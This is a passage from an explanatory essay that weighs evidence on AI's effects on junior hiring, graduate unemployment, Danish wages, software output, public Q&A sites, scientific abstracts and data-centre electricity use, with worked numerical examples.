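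The timing also supports them. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Deming has also argued that a junior employee is worth less to a firm if they will work from home. New York Fed economists likewise conclude in Liberty Street Economics that remote work contributed to young graduates' difficulties. Joshua Mask found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less, and found no consistent harm from AI exposure, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026).

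When two possible causes overlap this much, estimating their effects together tends to make the better-measured one look more important. A job advertisement states whether the employer offers remote work, but an exposure score is only a judgement about what a model could do. This difference might shrink the apparent effect of AI, although Lambert and Schindler got similar results with other exposure measures. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll data and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data and from how each team defined a junior worker.

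Remote work explains the start of the decline better than AI does. It doesn't explain as well why the payroll gap kept widening until mid-2026, since a one-time shift to remote work should have had most of its effect by then. The two causes may also be connected. When a firm turns junior jobs into written instructions and files so that people can do them from home, it also makes those jobs easier to hand to a model.

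### Why graduate unemployment didn't jump

If young people can't get into exposed jobs, more of them might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the household survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared summers only with other summers, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher from June to August than in the rest of the year.

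The unemployment rate for young US graduates was 7.3% in summer 2026, within the range of 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2024, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). It didn't rise significantly compared with the rate for older graduates or for young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026. They found some link between unemployment that summer and jobs suited to remote work.

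This contradicts the payroll result less directly than it seems to. Suppose 100 people graduate each year and 93 of them find work. In one year 50 get exposed jobs, and a few years later only 40 do, while the other ten work in shops and restaurants. Unemployment is 7% in both years, even though the number of graduates entering exposed jobs has fallen by a fifth.

The survey is also small for such a narrow question, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they split it by age and occupation. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used the same survey and found that unemployment among graduates in more exposed occupations had risen by 0.55 points. But the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so that figure excludes new graduates who have never had a job.

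In a ZipRecruiter survey, 47% of graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports. But applicants seldom learn why an employer stopped hiring. Fairlie and Wu think that 2026 may be the first year in which firms used AI enough for an effect on graduates to be detectable, and that later classes could fare worse.

### What Danish registers add

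An exposure score measures what a model could do in a job, whether or not anyone there uses one. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied actual use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Late in 2024, about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks, reported whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to monthly records of earnings and hours, so the researchers could compare users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch.

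Two years after the launch, the estimated effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily chatbot users. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had also fallen in Denmark, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that didn't. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that firms were replacing beginners with chatbots before 2025.

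The method has limits. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, so the method compares more use with less use. It also can't detect an effect that is the same for every firm. If clients start writing their own advertisements with ChatGPT, every marketing agency loses business, even those that have never used a chatbot, and the method finds no difference between agencies. The records also end in December 2024, before AI systems could do long programming jobs on their own.

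Small time savings are also a reason to expect a small effect on pay. *Large Language Models* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of this study, estimated that the average saving was 3% of working hours. Even if employers had passed half of that on to workers, pay would have risen by 1.5%, which is too small a rise for this study to rule out.

Work also changed in ways that don't appear in pay records. Among users whose employers had chatbot initiatives, about 17% had taken on entirely new tasks. Many teachers, for example, now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. Users were also more likely to change occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers, but there were too few of them to noticeably affect the average.

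Effects on pay may appear sooner among freelancers, whose clients can stop ordering work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In another study, demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24%.

Humlum told NPR that the firms that spend the most on AI subscriptions also hire the most, Infobae reports. This comparison can mislead about whether AI creates jobs, because a growing company has money for both subscriptions and hiring.

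### From code to products people use

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before accepting. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

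The order had little effect, and output per developer came close to double the earlier rate only in April 2026, ten months later. Developers started using AI at different times, so He and colleagues could compare each one's output before and after, and subtract the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Output rose about 12% when developers started using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. After strict adjustment for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the gain was about 1.5 times, so something else may have contributed to the doubling. Working more days explained at most a fifth of the increase.

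This is a far larger gain than METR found in its trials of experienced programmers, though METR measured time per task over a much shorter period. The company had also put no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound. With more code to review, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, but careless review can take longer than a few months to cause problems.

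Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared several stages of software production and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. There was no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Gains can shrink like this even if the tools work perfectly. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work in a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and getting it approved. An increase of 180% makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, so a release now takes

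0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77

of the time it used to, and the same team can produce 30% more releases. I chose 36% to match the result, but any job with slow steps that AI doesn't speed up has the same problem. Making the coding infinitely fast would raise releases by only 56%.

Downloads depend on what people want as well as on what programmers make. Users have limited time for new software, and if releases rise by 30% while total downloads stay level, downloads per release fall by 23%. Some of the new programs may also not have seemed worth writing when programming was expensive. But download counts can miss real benefits, such as a better version of a program people already have or a tool that a company builds only for itself.

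The same reasoning shows how the trials and the Danish results can both be right. Noy and Zhang's participants saved 11 minutes on a 27-minute task, or 41%. If tasks like that fill 7% of a person's working week, the saving is about 3% of the week. A forecast that applies the 41% to a whole economy will therefore greatly overestimate the time saved.

### Question sites, Wikipedia and scientific papers

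Programmers used to ask many of their questions in public. Thousands of people could later find an answer posted on the website Stack Overflow, and so could anyone collecting text to train a model. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the answer helps only that programmer.

In a 2024 paper, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where early versions of ChatGPT were less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The war in Ukraine could also have changed how much Russian programmers posted, but the mathematics forums gave a separate comparison. Ratings of quality didn't change significantly and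 experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the posts that disappeared weren't just the trivial ones.

The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. Neal Reeves and colleagues compared 12 language editions in 2024 and found that visits had risen after ChatGPT's launch, but by less in languages where ChatGPT was available. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views had dropped about 8% in a year. It found the drop after improving its detection of bots, some of which had been counted as people. Undetected bots can hide a fall in readership. For example, if a site goes from 100 human visits and 10 undetected bot visits to 92 and 25, its traffic seems to grow by 6% while human visits fall by 8%. The foundation blamed AI answers in search results and the popularity of social media, but total page views don't show how much each contributed.

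Researchers have also tried to estimate how much scientific writing comes from language models. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT's launch, such as "delves". They compared the number of 2024 abstracts containing such words with the number expected from earlier trends. The difference suggested that authors had used a model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, and up to 40% in some groups of papers.

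To see why this is a minimum, suppose that 20% of abstracts would normally contain one of the words, and 33.5% now do. If a model puts one of them into only 70% of the abstracts it works on, the share f of abstracts with a model's help satisfies

0.20 × (1 - f) + 0.70 × f = 0.335

so f is 27%, twice the difference. The error can also go the other way, because people pick up words from what they read and may write "delves" without any help. Once the word became a joke, authors had a reason to delete it, which makes later estimates harder to compare. Weixin Liang and colleagues used a related statistical method and put the share for computer science abstracts at about 22% by September 2024.

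None of these methods can show what the model did, so they would count a Korean biologist who used it to correct her English the same as a fraudster who used it to invent a whole study.

### Electricity

In 2021, when far fewer people used large models, Bender and colleagues objected to how much electricity they need. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's electricity. The figure for 2025 was about 485, a rise of 17%.

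Data centres also run email, video, banking and online shops, and their owners rarely publish separate figures for AI. The increase of 70 terawatt-hours, 14% of the 2025 total, isn't a good estimate of AI's share because AI already used some of the electricity in 2024 and other services may have caused part of the growth.

Sam Altman wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, though he didn't explain how OpenAI had measured it. ChatGPT received 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, which at that rate would use 0.32 terawatt-hours a year, less than a tenth of a per cent of the electricity data centres used. This estimate leaves out training, image and video generation, other companies' products, and agents that work for hours on one request, so it mostly shows that short text conversations account for little of that electricity.

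A global percentage also doesn't show how concentrated the demand is. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Finding out how much of that was for AI would require separate meter readings from the companies that run the data centres.
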